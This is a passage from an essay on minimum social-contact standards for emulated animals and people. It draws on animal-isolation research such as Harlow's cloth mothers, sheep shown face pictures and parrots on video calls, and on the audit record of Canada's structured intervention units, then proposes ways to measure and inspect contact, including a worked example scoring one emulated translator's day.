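The Essex criteria then translate roughly as follows.

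| Essex criterion | Equivalent for an emulated animal |
|---|---|
| Human | Of its own species, or another species that it treats as company |
| Face to face | Present to the senses that the species relies on |
| No physical barrier | Unchanged |
| Sustained and continuous | Unchanged, by the emulation's own clock |
| Empathy and genuine dialogue | Grooming, huddling, play and shared vigilance, in which each animal responds to the other |
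| Not only for routine, investigation or medical need | Unchanged, so a handler who appears only for procedures doesn't count |

The rule about barriers still applies because many animals need touch. Mice behind a wire mesh responded much like mice that lived alone. Primate researchers use the term "partial social isolation" for infant monkeys that can see, hear and smell others but not touch them, according to *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*.

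An animal doesn't need to know what its partner is made of, but it may care which individual it is with. Sheep, for example, can recognise each other's faces, so a familiar sheep and a strange one may not be equally good company.

The Five Domains model also includes two rules that would suit a social floor. First, an opportunity counts only if there is evidence that the animal uses it, so an operator would get no credit for a companion that an emulated mouse never approaches. Second, friendly contact with humans is scored on its frequency, variety, duration and form, and a zero on any of these makes the total zero. The Five Domains paper suggests using the same features for contact between animals. The Essex experts left out variety, among other things.

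### Pictures and mirrors

Even a photograph, the least responsive kind of companion, can calm an isolated sheep. In *Face pictures reduce behavioural, autonomic, endocrine and neural indices of stress*, da Costa, Leigh and Man (2004) isolated sheep and showed them pictures of familiar sheep, goats or upside-down triangles. The sheep faces calmed them most. The animals moved about and bleated less, their hearts beat more slowly, and they had lower levels of the stress hormones cortisol and adrenaline. Brain regions involved in stress and fear were also less active.

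China Daily's *Sheep put brave face on stress* (2004) reports that the team tested 40 sheep in a darkened barn. A goat's face calmed them less than a sheep's but more than a triangle (Milius, 2004), so even a rough likeness had some effect. However, each sheep was alone for only 30 minutes. *An inconsistent social buffering effect from a static visual substitute in horses* (Ricci-Bonot, Romero and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which a picture of another cow became less effective after cattle had been isolated for two hours. Similarly, the smell of food quiets hunger neurons only briefly unless a meal follows.

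Horses that live alone in stables often weave, swaying repeatedly from side to side. McAfee, Mills and Cooper (2002), in *The use of mirrors for the control of stereotypic weaving behaviour*, found that a mirror significantly reduced weaving and a similar habit of nodding. They could not tell whether the horses took the reflection for company or the mirror just gave them something to look at.

Mills and Riezebos (2005), in *The role of the image of a conspecific*, came closer to answering this by putting up three kinds of poster: a horse's face, a scrambled horse's face, and plain white. The horses were weaving in 5.6% of observations with the face, 14.9% with the scrambled version and 20.5% with the white poster. Since the scrambled poster also gave the horses something to look at, most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing a horse. Mills and Riezebos think the horses weaved out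 of acute frustration rather than boredom, which would explain why the picture's subject mattered so much.

A picture helps less when something frightening happens. Ricci-Bonot's team gradually introduced a large striped ball to 28 horses and, in other sessions, suddenly opened an umbrella near them. The horses may have reacted less to the ball with a poster of a relaxed horse nearby than with a scrambled poster, but their heart rates took just as long to recover. The poster made no significant difference with the umbrella. In the team's earlier experiment, a live companion reduced horses' reactions to the ball and helped their heart rates recover after the umbrella.

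Seeing other horses can even make things worse. *Global distribution and gap analysis of equine housing research* cites a survey in which frustrated behaviour was twice as common when horses could see others but not touch them. A poster may avoid this because the horses in it never walk away. But an animal can also investigate a substitute and find nothing there, and an emulation that ran for years would have plenty of time to do so. In *Are horses capable of mirror self-recognition?*, all four horses looked behind a mirror when it was uncovered, and none did when it was covered.

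The right substitute also depends on the species. Ricci-Bonot and colleagues describe experiments in which marmosets (small monkeys) had lower cortisol when they could hear their mates' calls, and rats froze less in a box that smelled of another rat. But the scent of a stressed rat makes other rats more anxious, so an operator who recorded that scent and played it back as company would do harm.

### Cloth mothers

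A picture can calm an animal for a while, but a young animal also needs company to learn how to behave with others. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Harry Harlow. *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes taking eight newborn rhesus macaques from their mothers and giving each of them two artificial ones. One was made of wire mesh, the other was a block of wood covered with sponge rubber and terry cloth, and both were warm. Four infants got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth mother.

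Both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother throughout 165 days of testing. When a moving toy bear frightened them, they ran to her, whichever mother had fed them. Harlow also put four of the infants in a strange room for three minutes at a time. With the cloth mother there, they explored the room and kept returning to her, and their distress scores were half what they were without her.

Soft cloth alone did not explain this. The infants often clutched a cloth nappy that Harlow had left in the room, but it never calmed them. Four other infants that had grown up without an artificial mother got no comfort from the cloth mother either. So the cloth mother helped only monkeys that already had a relationship with it, if "relationship" is the right word.

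Once the infants had that relationship, they could manage briefly without touch. After separating them from the cloth mother at about five and a half months, Harlow sometimes let them see her inside a clear plastic box. They were frustrated at first, but soon used the box as a base for exploring, and were only slightly more distressed than when they could hold her. They did much better than the mice that spent days behind the mesh, although each of the infants' tests lasted only three minutes.

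Warmth seems to matter as well as softness. *A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* describes one infant monkey that became less affectionate and explored less when researchers replaced its warm artificial mother with a cold one. It recovered when they returned the warm one. Another infant, which started with a cold mother, never became as affectionate as the first. This is only a hint, since there was one monkey in each condition, but an operator could easily forget to model temperature.

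Harlow described the cloth mother as having "infinite patience" and being available 24 hours a day, much as an operator might describe a simulated companion. In *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959), he concluded that, by every objective test he could devise, an infant monkey's relationship with it was "a full one".

The problems appeared later, in behaviour that can't be tested in infants. Arling and Harlow (1967), in *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys*, studied females that had grown up without their mothers or other young monkeys. When these females had infants of their own, they were distinctly deficient in basic maternal behaviour. The study can't show which loss mattered more. Still, an infant can be calm and attached to its companion yet lack something it will need as an adult.

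### A mother that moves

The cloth mother fell short partly because it didn't move. *Effects of maternal mobility, partner, and endocrine state on social responsiveness* (Anderson, Mc Kenney and Mason, 1977) compared four- and five-year-old macaques that had spent their first year with either a moving cloth mother or a stationary one. In nearly every behaviour measured, females from the moving group were more like wild-born females than those from the stationary group were.

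The results for males are harder to interpret. When they first met females, males from the stationary group interacted frequently, while males from the moving group mostly held back. But the females attacked and chased males from the stationary group more often. Males from the moving group adjusted their behaviour to each partner and seemed to benefit more from extended contact. An operator who judged adjustment only by how often an emulated monkey approached others would have picked the wrong group.

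The moving artificial mother presumably felt nothing, so part of what a young monkey needs from its mother doesn't require her to have a mind. Perhaps a mother that moves away forces an infant to pay attention and adjust, which is practice for dealing with other monkeys.

If so, a mother that responds to the infant might be better still. *Effects of a mechanical response-contingent surrogate on the development of behaviors* (Brunelli, Blake and Willits, 2014) tested this with 12 infant macaques in a laboratory nursery. Six had a woolly artificial mother that produced a vibrating heartbeat when they pushed a button and a recording of a mother's call when they sucked a pacifier. The other six had one that looked the same but didn't respond. After about five months of observations, there were no significant differences between the groups.

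This is weak evidence that responsiveness doesn't matter. The groups were small, and pressing a button that always produces the same heartbeat is barely an interaction. From around five weeks, every infant also had a live companion of about its own age, which may have made up for what the machine lacked.

The artificial mothers did seem to help in general. Brunelli and colleagues combined the two groups and compared them with ten infants from an earlier study that had live companions but only a small stuffed animal in place of the mother. The infants with artificial mothers clung to their companions less (in 6% of observation intervals, compared with 11%) and foraged more (11%, compared with 3%). The reduced clinging matters because young monkeys raised only with peers tend to cling to each other so much that they explore less. They are also more aggressive than monkeys raised by their mothers.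 So two infant macaques are not enough company for each other, although both are conscious and can touch freely.

### Parrots on a video call

Video calls between parrots test more directly whether a partner has to respond. Many pet parrots live without other birds, and putting two strangers in one cage can lead to injuries. Kleinberger, Cunha and colleagues (2023), in *Birds of a Feather Video-Flock Together*, taught 18 pet parrots to ring a bell and then touch a picture of the bird they wanted to call. Three left the study after the two-week training phase because they showed possible stress or little interest.

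The other 15 could make up to two calls of at most five minutes each in every three-hour session. They got no treats for calling in this phase, but still made 147 of a possible 234 calls. In the first phase, 14 of the 18 birds had reacted promptly when another parrot appeared on screen, and a few looked behind or around the screen when it left. All the owners thought their birds had benefited, and one reported that her parrot flew more after watching another parrot fly. But the owners had put a lot of work into the study and knew what the calls were for.

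The University of Glasgow's follow-up, *Polly wants a chatter* (2024), compared live calls with recordings. Nine parrots each had six sessions of each kind. They made 65 of a possible 108 live calls and 40 calls that played a recording. On average they engaged with a live bird for 266 seconds and with a recorded one for 166. One owner said their parrot quickly lost interest when the recorded bird didn't answer its calls.

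The parrots' choices differed much more between live and recorded calls than their owners' opinions did. Among owners, 77% thought their parrot had responded positively to live calls, and 70% thought so for recordings. It is therefore better to let an animal choose between companions than to ask an observer whether it looks happy. However, the study was small, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion about whether the parrots knew which calls were live.

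Even a preference for live calls would show only that parrots want a partner that responds. A program that answered each squawk at the right moment might have done as well as a live bird. Neither study compared calls with having another bird in the same room, or measured whether calls reduced feather-plucking, so they can't show how much of a parrot's need for company a call meets.

An emulated parrot could have a better connection than these birds did. Kleinberger and colleagues note that parrots probably see ordinary screens flicker, because their eyes register changes about twice as fast as ours. An operator could send images straight to the emulation's visual neurons at whatever rate those neurons need, and include the ultraviolet colours that many parrots see but screens don't show.

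### Living companions

A living companion doesn't have to be the same species. Wood, Mason and Kenney (1979), in *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys*, raised macaques with either dogs or artificial mothers, in outdoor cages with plenty to look at. Between 18 and 30 months of age, the monkeys raised with dogs looked at colour slides more often and for longer, and responded more to novelty. *Cognitive style* reports a similar five-year comparison. The two groups did equally well on most measures of problem solving, but the monkeys raised with dogs used more consistent strategies. The groups had also differed in how well they handled complex social interactions.

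The dogs had minds, but they also moved, played and responded, so these studies can't show whether the monkeys needed a companion with a mind. They do suggest that a companion of another species can be better for a young monkey than an object designed to resemble its mother.

Other species vary in how well they serve as company. *Enriching the social experience of young motherless monkeys with companion animals* (O'Neill-Wagner, 1998) reports that young monkeys formed long-term relationships with dogs and horses, and that sheep tolerated the monkeys but cats didn't. The University of Oxford's *Monkey friendships with other animals offer clues to the evolutionary origins* describes a review of more than 400 cases of primates being friendly with other species. Play and grooming were by far the most common activities, which is some reason to treat them as signs of company of any kind.

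Living companions can also repair the damage caused by isolation. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)* describes experiments from the 1970s in which Stephen Suomi and Harlow introduced four male macaques that had been isolated for six months to younger females with a normal upbringing. After six months with these "therapist" monkeys, the males behaved much like monkeys that had never been isolated and no longer made repetitive, purposeless movements. A later experiment by Novak and Harlow had similar results with monkeys that had been isolated for a year.

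This is encouraging for an emulation whose operator has neglected it, though very few animals took part. It also shows that the right companion may not be an equal, since a younger monkey is probably less threatening to one that doesn't know how to behave. An operator who copied the idea would also have to give the therapists time with healthier monkeys, because a disturbed male is poor company.

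### The companion in the laboratory

Many laboratories already keep a second animal as company for the one they are studying. According to the guidelines on anaesthesia, separation from the flock is easier on a sheep if at least one familiar animal stays with it. *Rhesus Monkeys See Who They Hear* describes a study of memory in five male macaques, each of which shared a cage with one compatible companion and could see and hear others in the room. The researchers did most of their cognitive testing in the home cage with the companion present, so the monkeys didn't have to give up company to take part. Some countries also have laws about keeping social animals together.

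A companion for an emulated animal would take no extra space or food, but it would roughly double the computing power needed. It could also make an experiment harder to repeat exactly, because a second animal adds behaviour that researchers can't control. This is less of a problem in software than in a real cage, because researchers could save the states of both animals and restart them together. They would then have to count any distress in the repeated runs, since each run would be a new experience for both animals.

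### A mouse, a macaque and a fruit fly

An adult female mouse is the easiest case. She needs at least one other mouse that she can huddle with, groom and sniff without a barrier, and the operator has to model touch, smell and warmth for both of them. The partner could probably be a copy of her. The main objection to a copy as a human's only companion was that it has no news and shares the original's mistakes, but mice don't exchange news. Laboratory mice of the same inbred strain are almost genetically identical and still make good company for each other. A copy would also have the same memories and presumably the same smell, and nobody knows how a mouse would react to that. The operator could watch whether the two groom and sleep together, and replace the copy with a different mouse if they don't. A male would need more care, since unfamiliar males often fight.

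For a **macaque**, age and upbringing matter far more. An adult that grew up in a group before its scan already knows how to behave around other macaques, so one or two compatible companions might be enough. But it may miss particular monkeys. Scanning kills the animal, so an operator could keep a bonded pair together only by killing both. An infant would need playmates and an adult that cares for it, and a soft moving object could at most supplement them. An operator that can't provide both the adult and the playmates shouldn't emulate an infant macaque.

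The **fruit fly** may not need company at all. Flies court, fight and gather on food, but it isn't clear that being alone feels bad to them, and the current virtual fly has hardly any internal state that could produce a social need. A more complete emulation would be worth testing. Researchers could run it alone, introduce a second fly, and check whether it sought more contact than a fly that had been in company all along. If it did, they should find out which signals it responds to before building an elaborate companion. A moving dot might trigger a fly's detectors, as it does in young zebrafish, but that wouldn't show that a dot meets the fly's need for company.

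### When neither partner has a concept of a mind

Suppose an operator builds a program that has no feelings but looks, smells and feels to the touch like a mouse, and responds as a mouse would to being groomed or pushed aside. Suppose also that an emulated mouse living with it shows no social rebound, keeps producing amylin, and behaves normally with real mice months later.

The case for accepting this companion is stronger for a mouse than for a person. Marta's copy could be upset on learning that her friends were a recording, because she cared whether anyone had been there. A mouse seeks warmth, touch and a partner that reacts. If it gets all of these, it is hard to name anything it wanted and didn't get. It seems odd to call a mouse deprived of something that makes no difference to its brain, its behaviour or anything it could care about, though someone could still hold that a good life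 for a mouse includes real dealings with other mice, whether or not the mouse can tell.

A better objection is that the operator might be wrong that the program provides everything a mouse needs. The cloth mother passed every test that Harlow had thought of by 1959. A program provides only what its builders knew to include, while a real mouse provides whatever mice need from each other, including things no researcher has identified, as long as the simulated channel carries them. More research could eventually answer this objection, but the tests would have to run for most of a mouse's life, and tests on young animals would have to continue until those animals had raised young of their own.

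The program may not save much money either. Chatbots learn to imitate people from huge amounts of human writing, and nothing comparable exists for mice. The easiest way to get a program that responds like a mouse to every kind of touch may be to run another mouse emulation, which the operator already has. An operator who kept improving the imitation instead would eventually have the same doubts about whether the program felt anything.

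The starting assumption, that an animal cares only about how its partner behaves, is less safe for macaques. They keep track of individuals and relationships, and may have some sense that others see and want things, so operators shouldn't rely on it.

Even for a mouse, an unfeeling companion would be better in one situation, a painful experiment. Under Sandberg's principle, a second emulated mouse has the same claims as the first. The operator has to keep the second mouse nearby to comfort the first, but a stressed rodent's scent can make its companion anxious too. A well-tested program could comfort the first mouse without distressing another.

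## Recording and testing whether contact took place

A social floor is of little use unless an outsider can tell whether an operator has met it. Canada has required daily contact for isolated federal prisoners since 2019, and its prison service has to keep records of that contact. The results show what can go wrong.

### Canada's structured intervention units

In 2019, appeal courts in British Columbia and Ontario found that the way Canada's federal prisons isolated people matched the UN definition of solitary confinement and violated prisoners' constitutional rights. Parliament replaced the segregation cells with 15 structured intervention units. Prisoners go there if leaving them in the main population would endanger somebody or interfere with an investigation.

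Canada's *Corrections and Conditional Release Act* (1992), as amended in 2019, requires the prison to give everyone in a unit the opportunity to spend at least four hours a day outside the cell and at least two hours interacting with others, which can fall within the four. Time in the shower doesn't count. The prison must make every reasonable effort to ensure that contact doesn't take place through bars, glass, door hatches or screens, and must record each time it does. It must also record every offer a prisoner turns down and any reason they give.

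Without records of contact, nobody could check whether it took place. Frank (2025) reported in *Province plans to begin tracking solitary confinement use in jails* that Manitoba's provincial jails did not track time in solitary confinement.

About 15 months after the units opened, the head of the federal prison service said, "We do not practice solitary confinement anymore." Around the same time, *Solitary Confinement, Torture, and Canada's Structured Intervention Units* (Sprott and Doob, 2021) analysed the service's own data on 1,960 stays of more than a day. In 28.4% of them, the prisoner never got the full four hours out of the cell, averaged two hours or less a day, and stayed for up to 15 days. Sprott and Doob counted these stays as solitary confinement. Another 9.9% met the same conditions but lasted more than 15 days, which the Mandela Rules prohibit.

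These figures measure time out of the cell, so they are only a rough guide to contact. Some prisoners may have talked to a chaplain in their cells, and others may have spent their time out of the cell alone. In response to an earlier report by the same researchers, the prison service had called its own data faulty. According to VICE World News' *Canada Is Torturing Inmates With Solitary Confinement, Study Says*, this time it replied that the law requires it to provide an *opportunity*.

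### Why refusals don't explain the missing hours

The government also appointed the Structured Intervention Units Implementation Advisory Panel, which Sprott and Doob both joined. Its final report, *Solitary Confinement and the Structured Intervention Units in Canada’s Penitentiaries* (2024), compares two of the prison service's own figures for 2023–24. Staff offered prisoners time out of their cells on 94.9% of the days when they could have gone out, but prisoners left their cells on only 32.1%. In 47% of the longer stays that began between January 2022 and June 2024, prisoners did not get their full two hours of contact on more than half of their days.

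The Correctional Service of Canada's internal audit, *CSC Audit and Evaluation of Structured Intervention Units* (2025), found similar gaps between April 2020 and March 2023. Staff offered interaction 94% of the time, and prisoners accepted 53% of the time.

If a prisoner refuses an offer, the prison has met its duty for that day, so it matters how many of the missing hours refusals can explain. The Structured Intervention Units Implementation Advisory Panel's *2023 to 2024 Annual Report* (2024) looked at 689 longer stays in 2023 in which prisoners missed their four hours on more than three-quarters of their days. Refusals were too rare to be the main reason, since 45% of these prisoners refused on no more than a fifth of their days, and 80% on no more than half. The panel calls the remaining shortfall "a mystery". Part of the explanation may be that a prisoner who accepts half an hour in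 the yard and gets no further offer has neither refused nor received four hours.

Region also made a large difference. Between 2022 and mid-2024, in 76% of the longer stays in the Pacific region, prisoners missed their four hours on more than three-quarters of days. In the Prairies, this was true of only 27% of the longer stays. Differences in how sociable the prisoners are probably don't explain so large a gap.

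A recorded refusal also shows little about what the prisoner refused. The panel mentions offers that nobody would want, such as standing alone in a bare yard at −20°C or sharing a room with someone likely to be aggressive. Going out could also mean giving up a chance to phone home. The auditors watched staff ask prisoners whether they wanted "programs" without explaining what that meant, and some prisoners changed their minds when they heard more. Others refused because they would have had to talk through a barrier. But some did want to be left alone, and one told the auditors about missing the old segregation cells.

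Under the Act, a prisoner's refusal releases the prison from its duty for the day, but refusing to interact with others is also one of the listed grounds for suspecting that isolation is damaging the prisoner's health. An operator should likewise investigate if an emulation repeatedly refuses contact, even if each refusal is valid.

### Isolation outside the records

The panel's mandate ended on 31 December 2024, according to Public Safety Canada's *Structured Intervention Units and the Implementation Advisory Panel*, but the units remain busy. The Correctional Service of Canada's *SIU Authorizations October 1st, 2025, to December 31st, 2025* (2026) reports 765 new authorizations in those three months, up from a quarterly average of 701 in the previous financial year.

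Isolation has also grown in places that the 2019 rules don't cover. *Hidden solitary* (Mehler Paperny, 2026) reports figures on observation cells, bare rooms where staff constantly watch prisoners they think may harm themselves. Prisons used them 859 times in 2018 and 1,316 times in 2024. "Dry cells" have no plumbing and hold people suspected of hiding something in their bodies. Prisons used these 160 times in 2022 and 291 times in 2024. Similarly, an operator could keep good records for the emulations it declares while running others that it doesn't record.

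### Offered, received and meaningful contact

Canada's experience shows why we need to distinguish between offered, received and meaningful contact. Offered contact is what the operator proposes, received contact is the time the emulation spends with somebody, and meaningful contact is the part of that time that meets a standard such as the Essex definition. Canada's prison service can report a figure of about 95% for offered contact while many prisoners receive very little.

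The third is the hardest to measure. A Canadian MP, quoted on openparliament.ca, asked whether there was any agreement about what "meaningful human contact" means, and whether the prisoner's opinion counts. Time out of a cell can involve no contact. The Spokesman-Review reports that Washington State's prison ombuds worries that extra time out of cell there just means time alone in another cell, called a "yard".

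Because an emulation may decline company, the social floor could fail the same way Canada's law did. To prevent this, an offer of contact should count only if the emulation knows who the partner is and what they would do together, and can accept without giving up other contact. The operator should also have to change an offer that the emulation keeps declining.

Even a well-designed minimum can become a target. The Independent Monitoring Boards' *IMB 2024 national annual report* (2025) found signs that staff in English young offender institutions had come to treat the minimum hours out of a room as a goal.

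### Four ways to measure contact

The simplest measure is a log of who met whom and for how long. Prison logs are often poor. The Canadian auditors observed 26 meetings in which staff told prisoners about reviews and decisions, but staff had entered only 11 of them in the system. The California Office of the Inspector General's *Special Review* (2026) also found that the state's records on restricted housing were incomplete and inaccurate. An operator's computer could time every conversation to the millisecond, but the log would still measure only the quantity of contact, so it would not distinguish an hour with a friend from an hour with a bully.

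When the count starts also matters. If a Canadian prisoner leaves a unit and returns a few days later, the records show two short stays instead of one long one. Of the 177 prisoners in the units on 24 March 2024 who had been there before, 71 had at some point started a new stay within four days of the last one, according to the panel's annual report. An operator could similarly break up the record of a long isolation by copying the emulation and deleting the original. The copy's log would begin at zero even though the copy remembered months alone, so a copy should inherit the original's record of isolation.

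An inspector could also ask the emulation whether it is lonely, which is the most direct measure of what contact is like for the person having it. Outside inspectors already survey prisoners, and in HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025–26*, 34% of men in England and Wales reported spending more than 22 hours locked up on weekdays. But an emulation may be afraid to complain about an operator that can delete it. The operator could also ask 20 copies and pass on the most cheerful answer, or question one emulation repeatedly, rolling it back each time, until it gave the answer the operator wanted. Even a free and honest answer can mislead, since people who are often lonely may crave company less.

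Behaviour is harder to coach. An inspector could give the emulation free access to company and measure its social rebound. A large rebound would suggest that its need had gone unmet. A small one is harder to interpret, because the young mice that spent four weeks alone approached others less. The emulation might also dislike the partner on offer.

Finally, an operator can read the emulated brain directly, which no prison can do with a prisoner. But a soft surface or a line of code can reduce the signal of social need without providing company. The experiments that identified this signal used mice, so an inspector wouldn't know exactly which neurons to watch in an emulated person. Comparing the running model with its original version might reveal deliberate edits, though ordinary learning would have changed it too.

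These measures fail in different ways, so an inspector can learn from conflicts between them. If the log shows two hours of company every day but the emulation rushes to talk to every new visitor, the inspector should find out who it spent those hours with. If the emulation says it is desperate but its isolation neurons show little activity, somebody may have altered them.

### Who should check

When Shalev inspects isolation units, she reads the records, watches how staff treat prisoners and chats with the staff. She looks for evidence that the prison tried other options before isolating someone. She also recommends checking whether the isolation was proportionate, lawful, accountable, necessary and non-discriminatory, which are five tests from the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee. These tests would suit emulations fairly well. For example, an operator that ran an emulation alone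 for a technical reason would have to show that no less isolating arrangement would have worked.

An inspector also needs to be independent and have real power. Canada appointed external decision-makers who can order a prisoner out of a unit, but the panel found that the prison service pays for their travel and can deny them access to prisoners. They also have to know a document exists before they can ask for it. They let the prisoner's isolation continue in 89% of 537 decisions. Many of those decisions may have been right, but one decision-maker released nobody in 62 cases, while two others released more than a third. Of 41 people ordered out, 15 were still in a unit more than 60 days after the case reached the decision-maker.

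The reviews are also slow. The first external review of how long someone has been in a unit starts after about 60 days, and an emulation running at 100 times human speed would experience more than 16 years in that time. In Canada, missed hours can trigger a review sooner, after five days in a row, but the same emulation would live through five days in 72 minutes. The Senate of Canada's *An Act to amend the Corrections and Conditional Release Act* (2024), a bill, would require a court order for stays of more than 48 hours. The emulation could still experience 200 days of isolation within that limit.

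For fast emulations, software would have to raise the alarm, and it should alert the inspector directly. The operator could then pause the emulation until somebody arranged company, so that it wouldn't experience the wait. Another option is an emulated inspector who works for a different organisation and runs at the same speed.

An independent visitor would need access to several things that a prison inspector never has to ask for:

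- **Every copy, running or paused.** The visitor should compare the operator's list with the total computing power it uses. Members of the Canadian panel did something similar when they visited units and found more prisoners there than in the official count.
- **Every rollback**, including the reason for it and how much experience it erased. As a rough check, the visitor could tell the emulation a password and ask for it at the next visit. If the emulation had forgotten the whole conversation, somebody had probably restored an earlier state.
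- **Both clocks**, to show how long each contact lasted for the emulation.
- **Some of the contact itself.** The visitor should sit in on a few sessions, with the emulation's permission, and see whether the log describes them correctly.
- **A private conversation.** The visitor would have to control the machine while they talked, because otherwise the operator could listen in or change the emulation's answers. The operator might still find out later by questioning the emulation, so it would need protection from retaliation.

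### Scoring one day

Suppose an emulated translator called Ana runs at 30 times human speed, except when her operator slows her down to talk to an engineer. Over 24 experienced hours, her log has four entries:

1. An engineer spends two hours with her. The first 90 minutes are memory tests and the last 30 are a chat about a film. The engineer then restores a state from ten minutes earlier, which erases the end of the chat.
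2. Ana watches a ten-minute video message from her brother and spends 15 minutes recording a reply. If he answers a day later, she will have waited a month.
3. She spends 75 minutes in a shared virtual room with Tomas, an emulation of somebody else, whom a different operator runs. They can see and touch each other. They spend the first 15 minutes dividing up a translation job and the rest talking about their families.
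4. She spends a three-hour evening with a simulated companion that she knows is a program.

The scores below are illustrative, and no existing standard works this way. The strict reading excludes all mediated contact. The functional reading requires a channel that keeps most of what contact needs and a partner who is probably conscious.

| Entry | Minutes in the log | Strict reading | Functional reading |
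|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's test session | 120 | 0 | 20 |
| Message from her brother | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Talk with Tomas | 75 | 0 | 60 |
| Evening with the companion | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 0 | 80 |

The strict reading counts every entry as zero, as it would for any emulation, so an inspector can't use it to tell a good operator from a bad one. The functional reading counts the part of the engineer's chat that Ana still remembers and her conversation with Tomas, excluding the work. Her brother's message is only a compensatory measure, though it may be the best part of her day. If the minimum is two hours, as in European prisons, she is 40 minutes short, although the operator's log shows nearly seven hours of "contact".

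Some of these scores depend on contested judgements. Someone who thinks contact only has to prevent harm might count the companion, which would bring the total to 260 minutes, well above the floor. If Tomas were a copy of Ana from that morning, the log entry could look the same, but the hour should probably count for less.

The operator could make up the shortfall by offering Ana another 40 minutes with Tomas or somebody else she likes. If she would rather read a book, the operator has still met the minimum for that day. If she turns down the same offer every evening for a month, the inspector should ask her what is wrong with it.
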